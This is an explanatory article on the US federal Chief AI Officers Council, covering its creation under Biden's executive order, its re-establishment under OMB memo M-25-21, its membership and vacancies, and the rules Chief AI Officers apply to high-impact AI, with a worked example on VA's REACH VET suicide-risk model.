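# The US federal Chief AI Officers Council: mandate and activity

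## What is the Chief AI Officers Council, and why was it created?

The Chief AI Officers Council is the forum in which the officials responsible for artificial intelligence (AI) at US federal agencies coordinate their work. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first convened it on 12 December 2023, on President Biden's instructions, and still runs it. Most of its members are Chief AI Officers (CAIOs). Each agency must name a CAIO to coordinate and promote its use of AI and manage the risks. The Council deals with the government's own AI, such as systems for searching patent files or looking for fraud, and does not regulate the companies that build AI.

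### Orders, memos and statutes

OMB is part of the Executive Office of the President. It prepares the President's budget and issues binding management instructions to the rest of the executive branch, usually as numbered memos from its Director to the heads of agencies. These memos rank below statutes, which only Congress can repeal, and executive orders, which direct the executive branch within the limits of statute and which any later president can revoke. OMB memos supply the working detail for both, and a later Director can replace them. All three kinds of rule now apply to federal AI. In *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted 94 current government-wide requirements in five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. Congress had no part in founding the Council,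 which began with an executive order and whose members got their duties from an OMB memo.

Many of these rules apply in full only to the "CFO Act agencies". The term comes from the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990, a financial management law whose list of agencies is now used as shorthand for the large ones. The 24 agencies are the fifteen cabinet departments and nine others: the Environmental Protection Agency, the General Services Administration, NASA, the National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of Personnel Management, the Small Business Administration, the Social Security Administration and the US Agency for International Development.

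### Uneven compliance, and a bill in the Senate

By 2023, many agencies had neglected their existing duties concerning AI. Only 5 of 40 agencies had published the AI plans that a 2019 order called for, according to *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a Stanford study by Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025). GAO found in December 2023 that agencies' lists of their AI uses had gaps and errors, and that two of the lists included items the agencies later decided were not AI. OMB had not written the guidance on acquiring and using AI that a 2020 statute required, so agencies had nothing to align their own plans to. The government also lacked a named person responsible for AI in each agency and someone at the center to coordinate them.

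Several groups had proposed that remedy. The National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that advises the President, lists the designation of CAIOs among the results of its advice in NAIAC (2024), its own account of its impact. In the Senate, Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill on 13 July 2023 that would have established both the officers and the Council in law.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Leadership To Enable Accountable Deployment Act*, or AI LEAD Act, would have required the Director of OMB to establish a Chief AI Officers Council within 90 days and to chair it. The members would have nominated a co-chair by majority vote. They would have included the CAIO of every CFO Act agency and a representative of an agency with high-level experience of scientific advice, a description that fits the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The bill would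 also have allowed the Council to form standing committees and working groups, and required it to exchange views with the existing councils of finance, personnel, procurement, IT and data officers, as well as with industry, universities and other governments. GAO would have had to report within two years on how effective the CAIOs were. The Act would have expired after ten years.

The Senate's homeland security committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 2 on 26 July 2023, according to the law firm Akin's *Senate Homeland Security Committee Advances Bill to Oversee Agencies’ Promotion of AI* (2023). The committee did not report the bill to the full Senate until 10 September 2024, the last action listed in the bill tracker Congress Docket's *AI LEAD Act* (2023). By the time Representatives Gerry Connolly and Andrew Garbarino introduced a House companion, the Council already existed, and MeriTalk,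 a news site on government technology, described the aim as making it permanent. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing either version.

### Section 10.1 of the executive order

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 10.1, which covers the government's own use of AI, gave the Director of the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to convene and chair an "interagency council", with the Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy as vice-chair (Federal Register, 2023). Its members were to include at least the heads of the 24 CFO Act agencies and the Director of National Intelligence, and the chair could add other agencies. Few agencies had a Chief AI Officer yet, and those without a permanent one were to send an official at the level of Assistant Secretary until they appointed one.

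The order describes the council's role only briefly. Its general task was to coordinate the development and use of AI in agencies' programs and operations. OMB also had to consult the council while writing new guidance for agencies, due within 150 days, and the council had to send a representative to a task force on hiring AI specialists.

OMB's Director, Shalanda Young, filled in more when that guidance came out. Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memo better known by its number, M-24-10, committed OMB to use the Council for at least four things:

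- promoting shared templates and formats;
- sharing best practices, including on how to respond when an AI incident may have harmed someone;
- sharing technical resources for testing and monitoring AI systems;
- pointing out good uses of AI that other agencies could adopt.

The Council's coordinating role is fairly weak. Neither Biden nor Young gave it its own budget or staff, or any power to overrule an agency. OMB kept the authority to issue binding rules, and the agencies kept control over decisions about particular systems.

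The Council's remit excludes national security systems, which are roughly those used for intelligence work, military command and weapons. Biden left AI in those systems to a separate memorandum. The exclusion applies to particular systems rather than whole agencies. The Department of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence both had seats on the Council, and an AI tool in an ordinary Defense personnel office would fall within its remit.

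Biden's order also set up a White House AI Council, which is easy to confuse with the Chief AI Officers Council. The Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy chaired the White House AI Council, which was made up of cabinet secretaries and senior presidential aides. It oversaw all areas of AI policy, including relations with industry. Members received a classified intelligence briefing at its first meeting, according to The Hill's *Biden administration holds first White House AI council meeting*. The Chief AI Officers Council worked several levels lower, on the agencies' own systems.

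### The Chief AI Officer's job

Young issued M-24-10 on 28 March 2024, the last of the 150 days Biden had allowed. She gave every agency 60 days, until 27 May, to designate a CAIO. The memo covered independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Biden's order had left out, because Young also relied on two statutes that define "agency" more broadly, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022.

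At the larger agencies covered by the CFO Act, the CAIO had to belong to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career and appointed managers, or hold an equivalent senior post. At other agencies, the CAIO had to be at least a GS-15, the highest grade on the ordinary federal pay scale. Every CAIO also had to be senior enough to deal regularly with the agency's leaders, up to the Deputy Secretary.

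Young was less exact about expertise. CAIOs needed "the necessary skills, knowledge, training, and expertise", but she did not require a particular degree or test. At the large agencies, AI itself, rather than data or IT in general, had to be a primary part of the role. Yet an agency could give the job to an existing employee, such as its Chief Information Officer or Chief Data Officer, if that person had significant expertise in AI. These two provisions are in tension, since a Chief Information Officer already has a full-time job in IT.

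The memo lists 21 responsibilities in three groups. Ten concern coordination. The CAIO advises the agency head on AI, maintains the agency's annual inventory of AI uses, drafts its plan for complying with the memo, tells the finance and personnel chiefs what money and skills AI will need, and represents the agency on the Council. Four concern innovation. The CAIO identifies promising uses, removes obstacles such as poor access to data or computing, makes sure the agency shares its code, and advocates for AI within the agency and to the public. Seven concern risk. The CAIO runs the agency's AI risk program, checks how systems perform once they are in use, can excuse a particular use from the memo's minimum practices (the safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety), and sets up controls to keep the agency from using AI that breaks the rules.

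The same official therefore both advocates AI within an agency and polices it. The memo partly addresses this by requiring each CFO Act agency to convene an AI Governance Board of its own senior officials by the same May deadline. The Deputy Secretary or equivalent chairs the board and the CAIO is vice-chair, and Young advised against giving either role to anyone else. The full board meets at least twice a year. Its members must include the officials in charge of privacy, civil rights, cybersecurity, procurement, budget and legal matters, and agencies could use an existing committee if it met these conditions. Peters's bill would have made the CAIO chair of the board, but under M-24-10 the CAIO answers to a superior there.

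### Who the agencies appointed

Some agencies had appointed CAIOs before the memo. Eric Hysen, Chief Information Officer of the Department of Homeland Security, had been its CAIO since September 2023, before Biden signed the order. He told Axios in May 2024 that AI took up more than half of his working time. That same week, an OMB spokesperson told Axios that all 24 CFO Act agencies and "dozens of smaller agencies" had named a CAIO, but OMB gave no exact total.

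No public tally for July 2024 has been found. The nearest later one is from 20 October 2024, when Wang and colleagues searched official websites for the CAIOs of 266 agencies and found them for 80, or 30 percent. These included all 24 CFO Act agencies and 9 of the 11 other agencies with at least 1,000 employees. The overall figure is low partly because the researchers counted bureaus within departments as separate agencies, though it was never quite clear whether each bureau needed its own CAIO. Among agencies that are not part of a larger one, 76 percent had publicly named a CAIO. Agencies could also have appointed one without announcing it.

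Of the 80, 71 held another post at the same time, most often Chief Information Officer. In interviews with the researchers, CAIOs defended this as practical because the deadline was short, funding was limited, and an insider already knew the agency's systems. Some at larger agencies saw the benefit of a full-time role, because inquiries from Congress and the press alone could take up the time of someone with two jobs. Only the Department of Justice brought in someone from outside government, a computer science professor. Just over half of the CAIOs had worked in technology outside government, but far fewer had worked on AI.

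### What the Council did up to January 2025

OMB convened the Council's first meeting on 12 December 2023, about two weeks before Biden's 60-day deadline. OMB chaired the meeting and OSTP was vice-chair, according to Akin's *OMB Kicks Off First Chief AI Officers Council Meeting* (2023), published the same day. GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) gives the fullest official account, but it is brief. The auditors knew of the meeting from an invitation that OMB showed them, and they add only that it focused mainly on the CFO Act agencies. They rated the duty to convene the Council "fully implemented" because OMB had brought the right agencies together, but they did not assess the results. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director who led the work, later said the Council was created "so that we can coordinate, not reinvent 26 different wheels", as MeriTalk reported.

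Some accounts date the Council to 2024, probably because they count its start differently. The forum began in December 2023 but became a council of Chief AI Officers in the proper sense only the following spring. Biden's order refers only to an interagency council, and many of the people entitled to attend in December 2023 were stand-ins because OMB had not yet defined the post of CAIO. The memo followed in March 2024, and the deadline for appointments was in May. OMB also announced new leaders that year, according to MeriTalk's *Meet the Expanded Roster of Federal Agency CAIOs*, with Clare Martorana, the Federal Chief Information Officer (the OMB official in charge of government-wide technology policy), as chair and Austin Bonner, a deputy chief technology officer at OSTP, as vice-chair.

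The same article mentions later meetings in one sentence, which says that OMB and OSTP had "regularly convened" the CAIOs since December to coordinate their efforts and prepare for the new guidance. There is no public record of how often they met, on what dates or with what agenda, and there are no published minutes. *About CAIOC*, on the Council's website, describes only the Council's purpose and membership.

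The Council's part in the guidance is just as hard to trace. OMB published a draft of M-24-10 on 1 November 2023, two days after the order and six weeks before the Council first met. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) records 208 public comments, and the comment period closed on 5 December. The Council's members could therefore have influenced only the revision, between mid-December and late March. Biden had required OMB to consult them, and OMB may well have done so at length, but no document shows what they asked for or whether it changed the text.

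There is even less public evidence about shared templates. OMB gave agencies a template for their compliance plans, the public accounts of how they would carry out the memo, but Wang and colleagues had to reconstruct it from sentences that appeared word for word in several agencies' plans. It is unknown whether the Council helped draft it. The public record also lists no Council working groups from this period. By contrast, the CDO Council, the equivalent forum for Chief Data Officers, published a review of its year in 2024 that described its expanding working groups and the tools it had produced.

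An insider whom Wang and colleagues interviewed anonymously felt that the Council had too little actual knowledge of AI. This is one person's impression, but it fits what the researchers found about the members' careers.

On 15 January 2025, Martorana published findings from the agencies' latest inventories, which listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in total. The findings appeared on the website of the CIO Council, the older forum for Chief Information Officers. Five days later, President Trump revoked the order under which OMB had convened the Chief AI Officers Council.

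## How did the Council survive the order that created it, and what does it do now?

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had instructed OMB to convene the Council. The Council survived because OMB re-established it in its own memo about ten weeks later. It now operates under the authority of OMB's Director, who can extend it past its end date of April 2030 or close it sooner. In July 2026 its website listed 21 member agencies. The chair, Gregory Barbaccia, left government at the end of August 2026, and no successor has been publicly confirmed.

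### From the revoked order to a new memo

Trump revoked Biden's order, but M-24-10 rested partly on statute and stayed in force until OMB replaced it. So in early 2025 agencies still had to have a CAIO, but OMB no longer had to convene the CAIOs.

On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which set out a policy of American dominance in AI. It gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and a companion memo on buying AI, and the President's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Because Trump had asked for a revision, OMB could keep whatever fitted the new policy.

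OMB Director Russell Vought issued the new version, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025), on 3 April, ten days late. It replaced M-24-10 entirely but kept much of its structure. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* lists the CAIOs and the inventories of AI uses among the surviving parts. The administration nonetheless presented the change as cutting red tape. In *White House Releases New Policies on Federal Agency AI Use and Procurement*, Barbaccia blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

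### The Council's new terms

Vought's memo, M-25-21, gave OMB 90 days, until 2 July 2025, to convene the Council. OMB's Director chairs it or designates a senior OMB official to do so. The members are the CAIOs of the CFO Act agencies, representatives of OSTP and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and anyone the chair adds. OSTP's Director was vice-chair under Biden's order, but the memo provides for no vice-chair. AI in national security systems is still outside the Council's remit.

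Vought kept three of the four tasks that Young had listed in 2024: shared templates, technical resources and examples of good uses. He left out the fourth, sharing best practices, including those for responding to AI incidents. Biden had also required OMB to consult the Council on its guidance, but M-25-21 contains no equivalent. The Council must now help agencies comply with the memo and advance the principles for government AI that Trump set out in a December 2020 executive order.

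Even the Council's work on templates may matter little, because it covers only optional material. Under M-25-21, OMB itself provides the templates for agencies' AI strategies and compliance plans, and writes the instructions for their inventories.

Under Vought's memo, the Council will expire on 3 April 2030, five years after the memo's date, unless OMB's Director extends it. GovCIO Media's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* instead counts the five years from the Council's creation. Either way, the administration that takes office in January 2029 will decide whether to extend it. A Director could also abolish the Council earlier by rewriting the memo.

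Only a statute would give the Council firmer protection. Peters's AI LEAD Act would have done so, but it lapsed in January 2025. A different AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, concerns liability for harm caused by AI products.

### What changed for the CAIOs

Each agency had until 2 June 2025 to keep its CAIO or designate a new one. M-25-21 lists ten duties for the post, compared with 21 in M-24-10, but these counts overstate the difference because one of the ten, overseeing "high-impact" AI (uses with significant effects on people's rights or safety), has five parts. CAIOs still advise the agency head, maintain the inventory and represent the agency on outside bodies, and they must also support efforts to track spending on AI.

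Vought relaxed the requirements for the CAIO post. At agencies outside the CFO Act, a CAIO can now be a GS-14, one grade lower than before. He also dropped the rule that AI must be a primary part of the CAIO's job at large agencies. He kept Young's provision letting agencies appoint a serving Chief Information Officer, so an agency can now openly treat the post as a second job.

CFO Act agencies must still have an AI Governance Board with the same leadership as before, but M-25-21 sets no minimum number of meetings and requires a seat for procurement officials only "when relevant". Agency heads must let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risks of particular uses, so other people make many of the decisions through a process the CAIO designs. The CAIO remains both advocate and overseer, but Vought puts advocacy first, writing in his summary of the memo that the CAIO's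 purpose is to "champion their agency's AI goals".

### An unclear restart

It is not clear when OMB first convened the Council under M-25-21. On 23 July 2025, three weeks after the deadline, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommended formalizing the Council as the "primary venue for interagency coordination and collaboration on AI adoption". The word "formalizing" suggests that the arrangements were unfinished, though in April Vought had already called the Council the primary body for this work.

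The plan also directed the Council to start working with other federal councils, including those for data, IT, personnel and privacy officials. Peters had proposed similar coordination in 2023, but Vought's memo had not mentioned it.

Outsiders remained unsure of the Council's status for a long time. GovCIO Media updated its roster of AI officials in October 2026, but the introduction still describes a new council that OMB is about to launch. In June 2026, another Brookings study, *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), described the Trump-era Council as "still in the early stages of organization", more than a year after M-25-21 and two and a half years after the Council's first meeting.

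### Members and leadership

The purposes listed on the Chief AI Officers Council's website repeat the tasks in M-25-21 almost word for word. In July 2026, the site's membership page, *Leadership & Members*, listed 21 of the 24 CFO Act agencies. It lists the Department of Defense as the Department of War, the name the administration now uses.

The administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development in 2025 and moved its remaining work to the State Department, which explains one of the three absences from the list. The website doesn't explain why the list omits the Small Business Administration and the Social Security Administration, whose CAIOs should be members under M-25-21. It also describes OSTP and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as members but does not list them, so the list is probably not a full record of who may attend.

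Barbaccia became Federal CIO in January 2025 and later also took the title of Federal Chief AI Officer. FedScoop's coverage page, *Federal CAIO Council*, describes him as the first person in that role. One page of the Council's website names the Federal CIO as chair, and another names the Federal Chief AI Officer. The discrepancy didn't matter while Barbaccia held both titles, but it would if OMB gave them to different people.

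OMB confirmed that Barbaccia's last day would be 31 August 2026 but did not say who would act in either role, according to Federal News Network's *Federal CIO Barbaccia leaving in August* (2026). On 24 September, GovCIO Media's *Federal CIO Tracker* still listed the holder of the OMB post as "Unknown" and Thomas Flagg as deputy.

Six days later, several unnamed sources told FedScoop that the White House had picked Carter Farmer, Chief Information Officer (CIO) of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as federal CIO. *EPA CIO Carter Farmer picked to be the new federal CIO* (Will and Alder, 2026) includes no comment from OMB, but Barbaccia congratulated Farmer on the record and the EPA had just advertised Farmer's job. Even if Farmer has the post, he does not necessarily chair the Council, because under M-25-21 OMB's Director is the chair until the Director designates someone else.

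Farmer's public remarks fit the Council's purpose fairly well. He has warned against treating AI as the answer to any problem, and in June he advised agencies to reuse one another's work because there was "no need for you to go out there and be a trailblazer". However, he credited the older CIO Council with reusing AI work across government.

### Vacancies and acting officials

Many member agencies also appear to lack a permanent CAIO. GovCIO Media's roster of 19 October 2026 covers 20 of the 21 agencies (all but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission) and lists an acting CAIO or none for 11 of those 20.

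| Status of the CAIO, October 2026 | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Named, and not described as acting (9) | Agriculture, Commerce, Education, EPA, General Services Administration, Interior, Labor, Treasury, War |
| Acting (7) | Health and Human Services, NASA, National Science Foundation, Office of Personnel Management, State, Transportation, Veterans Affairs |
| Unknown (4) | Energy, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, Justice |

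These counts are approximate. The reporters relied partly on LinkedIn profiles, and the officials listed for Interior and the Office of Personnel Management use other titles there. A position listed as "unknown" is not necessarily vacant. Energy, for instance, has a deputy CAIO, Helena Fu. Agencies must tell OMB within 30 days when a CAIO leaves, but M-25-21 does not require them to tell the public.

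Some of the gaps show a drawback of giving one person two jobs, which is that both fall vacant when that person leaves. Antoine McCord was both Chief Information Officer and CAIO at Homeland Security until August 2026. The department has since named an acting Chief Information Officer, but it is unclear whether he also took over the CAIO role. Housing and Urban Development likewise lost the holder of both posts when Eric Sidle moved to Interior.

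Acting appointments can also last a long time. Amy Ritualo has been the State Department's acting CAIO since January 2025. At the National Science Foundation, one acting CAIO left in January 2026 after nine months and another reportedly took over. A few officials have served throughout. Christopher Alvares has been CAIO at the Department of Agriculture since 2023, and Zach Whitman has held the role at the General Services Administration since November 2023.

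In October 2026, Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* examined 27 former CAIOs and found that the post mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. One would expect this if most of them held the post alongside another job in technology or data.

### Did the Council move from governance to adoption?

Denford and colleagues argue that the Council kept its form under Trump but changed its purpose. They call Biden's approach "governance-led adoption", in which agencies expanded their use of AI through inventories, reviews and safeguards. They call Trump's "adoption-led governance", in which the safeguards remain but should not slow deployment. They expect the Council to spend less time on common procedures and more on removing obstacles, and they expect CAIOs to be judged mainly on whether they get systems into use. They also see a risk that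 agencies with strong technical staff will pull further ahead of the rest.

Their evidence includes a comparison of 17 Biden-era members with nine Trump-era members, using data from Leadership Connect, a commercial directory of officials. They report that 89 percent of the Trump group had their previous job in government, against 19 percent of the Biden group. They infer that Biden's Council was meant to bring in outside ideas, and Trump's to apply AI within government.

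These figures are too weak to support that inference. The 89 percent is eight of nine people, so one person changes the result by 11 points. The 19 percent matches three out of 16 but no whole number out of 17, so one Biden-era member may be missing from the calculation. The nine members also represent fewer than half of the agencies on the Council's own list.

The study also classified Biden-era members by their last job before joining the Council, but Trump-era members by their current job. Serving on the Council normally means having a government job, so if the 89 percent is based on that coding, it reveals little about where the members came from.

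The Biden-era figure is also hard to reconcile with earlier research. It suggests a Council drawn from other sectors, but Wang and colleagues had found only one CAIO hired from outside government, at the Justice Department.

The membership lists also have problems. They include two Secretaries of State, Antony Blinken and Marco Rubio. Biden's order gave seats to agency heads, but M-25-21 gives them to CAIOs, and the State Department's acting CAIO is Ritualo, not Rubio. The Trump-era list also includes Jonathan Mayer, who left the Justice Department in early 2025, according to GovCIO Media. Mayer and Alvares became CAIOs under Biden. Mangala Kuppa at Labor and Vijay Sharma at Education appear only on the Biden-era list, yet both still led their departments' AI work in October 2026.

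The memos give more support to the argument about purpose. Vought dropped the Council's work on responding to incidents, loosened the requirements for CAIOs and made faster adoption the stated aim. But he kept mandatory safeguards for high-impact AI, and Young's CAIOs already had to promote AI as well as control it. The change is one of emphasis, and outsiders cannot tell how much it has affected the Council's work without minutes or a list of its products.

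### The "super intelligence" order

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". For now, existing legal definitions remain the same, as Dickey pointed out the next day in *AI by any other name?*. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition of the new term, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

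For example, DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that an internal State Department cable applied the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records.

By mid-October several CAIOs had new titles. Treasury had a chief SI officer, Health and Human Services an acting chief super intelligence officer, and NASA an acting chief data and super intelligence officer. Other agencies still used "AI" in their titles. Because the legal definitions are still in force, a chief SI officer has the same duties under M-25-21 as a CAIO.

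### Jay Clayton's task force

In early October 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its work differs from the Council's. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). It will also handle the government's relations with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, none of which the Council deals with.

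The task force is also much closer to the President. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, Director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report directly to Trump and his chief of staff, whereas the Chief AI Officers Council works through OMB. In this respect the task force is more like Biden's White House AI Council.

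The task force and the Council could still overlap. Clayton's office and Michael's and Kupor's departments all have seats on the Council, and the task force will advise on the government's overall AI strategy, which could include agencies' own use of AI. Trump has not said how the task force should work with the CAIOs.

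## What must a Chief AI Officer check before an agency uses or buys AI?

Before an agency uses AI, it must decide whether the use is "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. If it is, the agency must apply seven minimum practices, obtain a waiver from its CAIO or stop using the AI. Other uses are exempt from these requirements. The CAIO tracks these decisions and has a mainly advisory role in purchases.

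### Deciding whether a use is high-impact

The rules apply to particular uses of AI rather than to products. An agency could use the same language model to tidy up meeting notes, which would not be high-impact, and to decide benefit claims, which would be. The rules leave out basic research and software that only follows human-written instructions, but they do not exclude any system for being too simple.

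M-24-10 had two categories of AI, which could overlap. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision that had a legal or similarly significant effect on a specific person's or organization's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. It was "safety-impacting" if its output could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. M-25-21 merged the two into "high-impact AI", whose definition is similar but no longer mentions the environment.

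Neither memo defines "principal basis", although the definitions in both depend on it. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. But a footnote says that AI can play a part in a sensitive decision without being a principal basis for it, and agencies have relied heavily on that distinction.

To make classification easier, both memos list purposes that agencies must presume are covered. M-25-21 has 15 entries, including medical diagnosis, face matching by police, immigration risk assessments, and decisions on benefits and federal hiring. Young's memo had 28 entries across two lists, with one long medical entry on both. M-25-21 drops several of them, including protecting elections, detecting emotions, monitoring students and advising on child custody. These uses can still meet the general definition, but agencies no longer have to presume that they do.

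Young applied the presumption to AI that would "control or significantly influence" a listed decision, but Vought also narrowed this to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for one. Read literally, the new wording is circular, because an agency has to settle the hardest part of the definition before the presumption applies.

An agency can also decide that a listed use does not qualify. Under M-24-10, only the CAIO could make that decision, after a documented risk assessment, and the CAIO had to tell OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, any "appropriate agency official" can make it by notifying the CAIO in writing. That official may well be in the office that wants the tool. The CAIO can overrule the decision at any time and must give OMB the paperwork on request. Agencies reported 110 such uses in their 2025 inventories, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party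 register built from OMB's data.

### The minimum practices

M-24-10 had 15 minimum practices, six of which applied only to rights-impacting AI. M-25-21 has seven, all of which apply to every high-impact use. Operator training and public feedback appear in both memos. The table compares the other main provisions.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact |
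| Impact assessment | Required; the benefits must meaningfully outweigh the risks | Required; adds a cost analysis and the signature of the official accepting the risk |
| Testing | Before use, in conditions close to real ones | Before use, reflecting expected real-world outcomes |
| Independent review | A separate step, by the CAIO, a board or another office | Part of the impact assessment, by someone who did not work on the AI |
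| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review at least once a year | Ongoing, with "periodic" human review where feasible |
| Human oversight | Agency identifies decisions the AI may not make alone; fail-safe if a person cannot step in at once | Oversight "suitable" for the use; fail-safe where practicable |
| Discrimination checks | Rights-impacting AI only: test for disparities between groups, then reduce harmful ones or stop | No separate test; assessment and monitoring cover unlawful discrimination |
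| Notice | To people who interact with the AI and, if it is rights-impacting, to those it counts against | None, except in pilots |
| Appeal | Rights-impacting AI only, where practicable | All high-impact AI, "when appropriate" |
| Opt-out | Rights-impacting AI only, where practicable | Pilots only, when possible |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024; OMB could grant one extension of up to a year | 3 April 2026; no extension procedure |

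The independent reviewer has less power than before. M-24-10 required the review to confirm that the system worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. Under M-25-21, the reviewer records any concerns, and the official accepting the risk must see them but can go ahead anyway.

### Waivers, shutdowns and pilots

If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using the AI unless the CAIO waives one or more of the practices for that specific system. The CAIO cannot delegate this power. To grant a waiver, the CAIO must find in writing, after a risk assessment, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

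This test, which Vought kept from M-24-10, concerns the effects of carrying out the practice, not the effects of switching off the system. An agency whose only problem is late paperwork therefore has no obvious ground for a waiver.

The CAIO must keep a central record of waivers, tell OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking one, and certify each year that each waiver is still valid. OMB does not have to approve waivers. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver and of each decision that a listed use is not high-impact, with the reasons. An agency with no such waivers or decisions must say so, as the Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) did for its own office in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025).

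M-25-21 exempts pilots from its minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the CAIO certifies and tracks them. People must be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The memo sets no maximum size or length for a pilot. M-24-10 encouraged pilots as a last stage of testing but did not exempt those operating in real-world conditions.

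### Is the shorter list better?

Vought argues that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk and that redundant ones slow down useful projects. Some of the cuts support this. M-24-10 had separate practices for monitoring a system, re-evaluating its risks and mitigating new ones, which are hard to tell apart in practice. Charles Worthington, then VA's CAIO, told colleagues in an internal email published by the ACLU (2025) that the new policy kept many of the old requirements "but slimmed down". He thought it was consistent with what VA was already doing.

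The stronger objection is that Vought dropped notice, opt-outs and tests for disparities rather than merging them. These protected people outside the agency, who cannot see how a system works. Losing notice also weakens the right to appeal. Someone refused a benefit will usually hear about the refusal, but may not know that AI contributed to it and so may not ask for a review of its part.

### A worked example: VA's suicide-risk model

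Since 2017, VA has used a model called REACH VET to scan health records and identify the 0.1 percent of patients at highest risk of suicide. Coordinators at VA medical facilities see the names on a dashboard and work with clinicians to contact the veterans and write safety plans, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI suicide prevention tools aren’t meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025). Veterans can decline the help. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) reported that the model is in VA's 2025 inventory. In 2024, VA classified all its suicide-prevention tools as safety- and rights-impacting.

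**Classification.** REACH VET affects health and safety, and M-25-21 lists patient risk assessment among the purposes for which AI is presumed to be high-impact. M-24-10 specifically named suicide-risk assessment. VA could argue that the model is not a principal basis for any decision, since a person reviews the information and decides whether to contact the veteran. Government Executive (2025) reported that VA's Evan Carey also told Congress that veterans' care "does not depend only on" the tool.

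However, the model's output determines whose names the coordinators see. GAO found that the model identified veterans whom other methods had missed, and its output was probably the main reason those veterans were contacted. The case for treating REACH VET as high-impact is therefore strong.

**Testing and impact assessment.** VA would have to set out the model's benefits, data, costs and possible harms, and have someone who did not develop the model review the assessment. Government Executive reported that a 2021 study linked the program to fewer nonfatal suicide attempts and fewer inpatient mental health admissions. This is some evidence of benefit, but it does not prove that the program caused the improvement.

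VA released REACH VET 2.0 in 2025. *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes how researchers developed it using 650 predictors and the 2016 to 2019 records of more than 7 million veterans. They reported that it identified cases better than before. Because the records end in 2019, VA also needs to monitor how well it works on current patients.

**Discrimination.** Critics said VA's original suicide-risk model overlooked women. The new version accounts for military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, and no longer uses race or ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Removing race does not guarantee equal accuracy, because other variables can stand in for it, but the researchers reported equitable performance across demographic groups. M-24-10 would have required VA to test for such disparities,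 but M-25-21 does not explicitly require this.

**Oversight and appeal.** The coordinators need training, and clinicians provide the human oversight. An appeal is harder to design because a veteran whom the model misses will probably never know. A veteran whom it flags can decline help, but M-25-21 does not require VA to let veterans opt out of the scoring itself.

VA could keep using the model if it met all seven practices by 3 April 2026. Otherwise it needed a waiver or had to stop. VA told Military Times that it discontinues any use it cannot bring into compliance.

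### The hiring memo

On 27 August 2026, Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), advised agencies that several uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact, although pre-employment screening and hiring are on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) covers drafting job announcements, screening résumés, summarizing and scoring candidates, checking files before an offer and analyzing past hiring.

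Kupor's reasoning depends on whether the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision. He argues that if an official independently reviews the evidence and the AI's reasoning before adopting its work, the decision is based on the official's review rather than the AI's output. A person's approval alone is not enough, so the use is high-impact if the official accepts AI summaries without checking the underlying records. Using a scoring tool is also high-impact in most cases if nobody can trace its results to the application.

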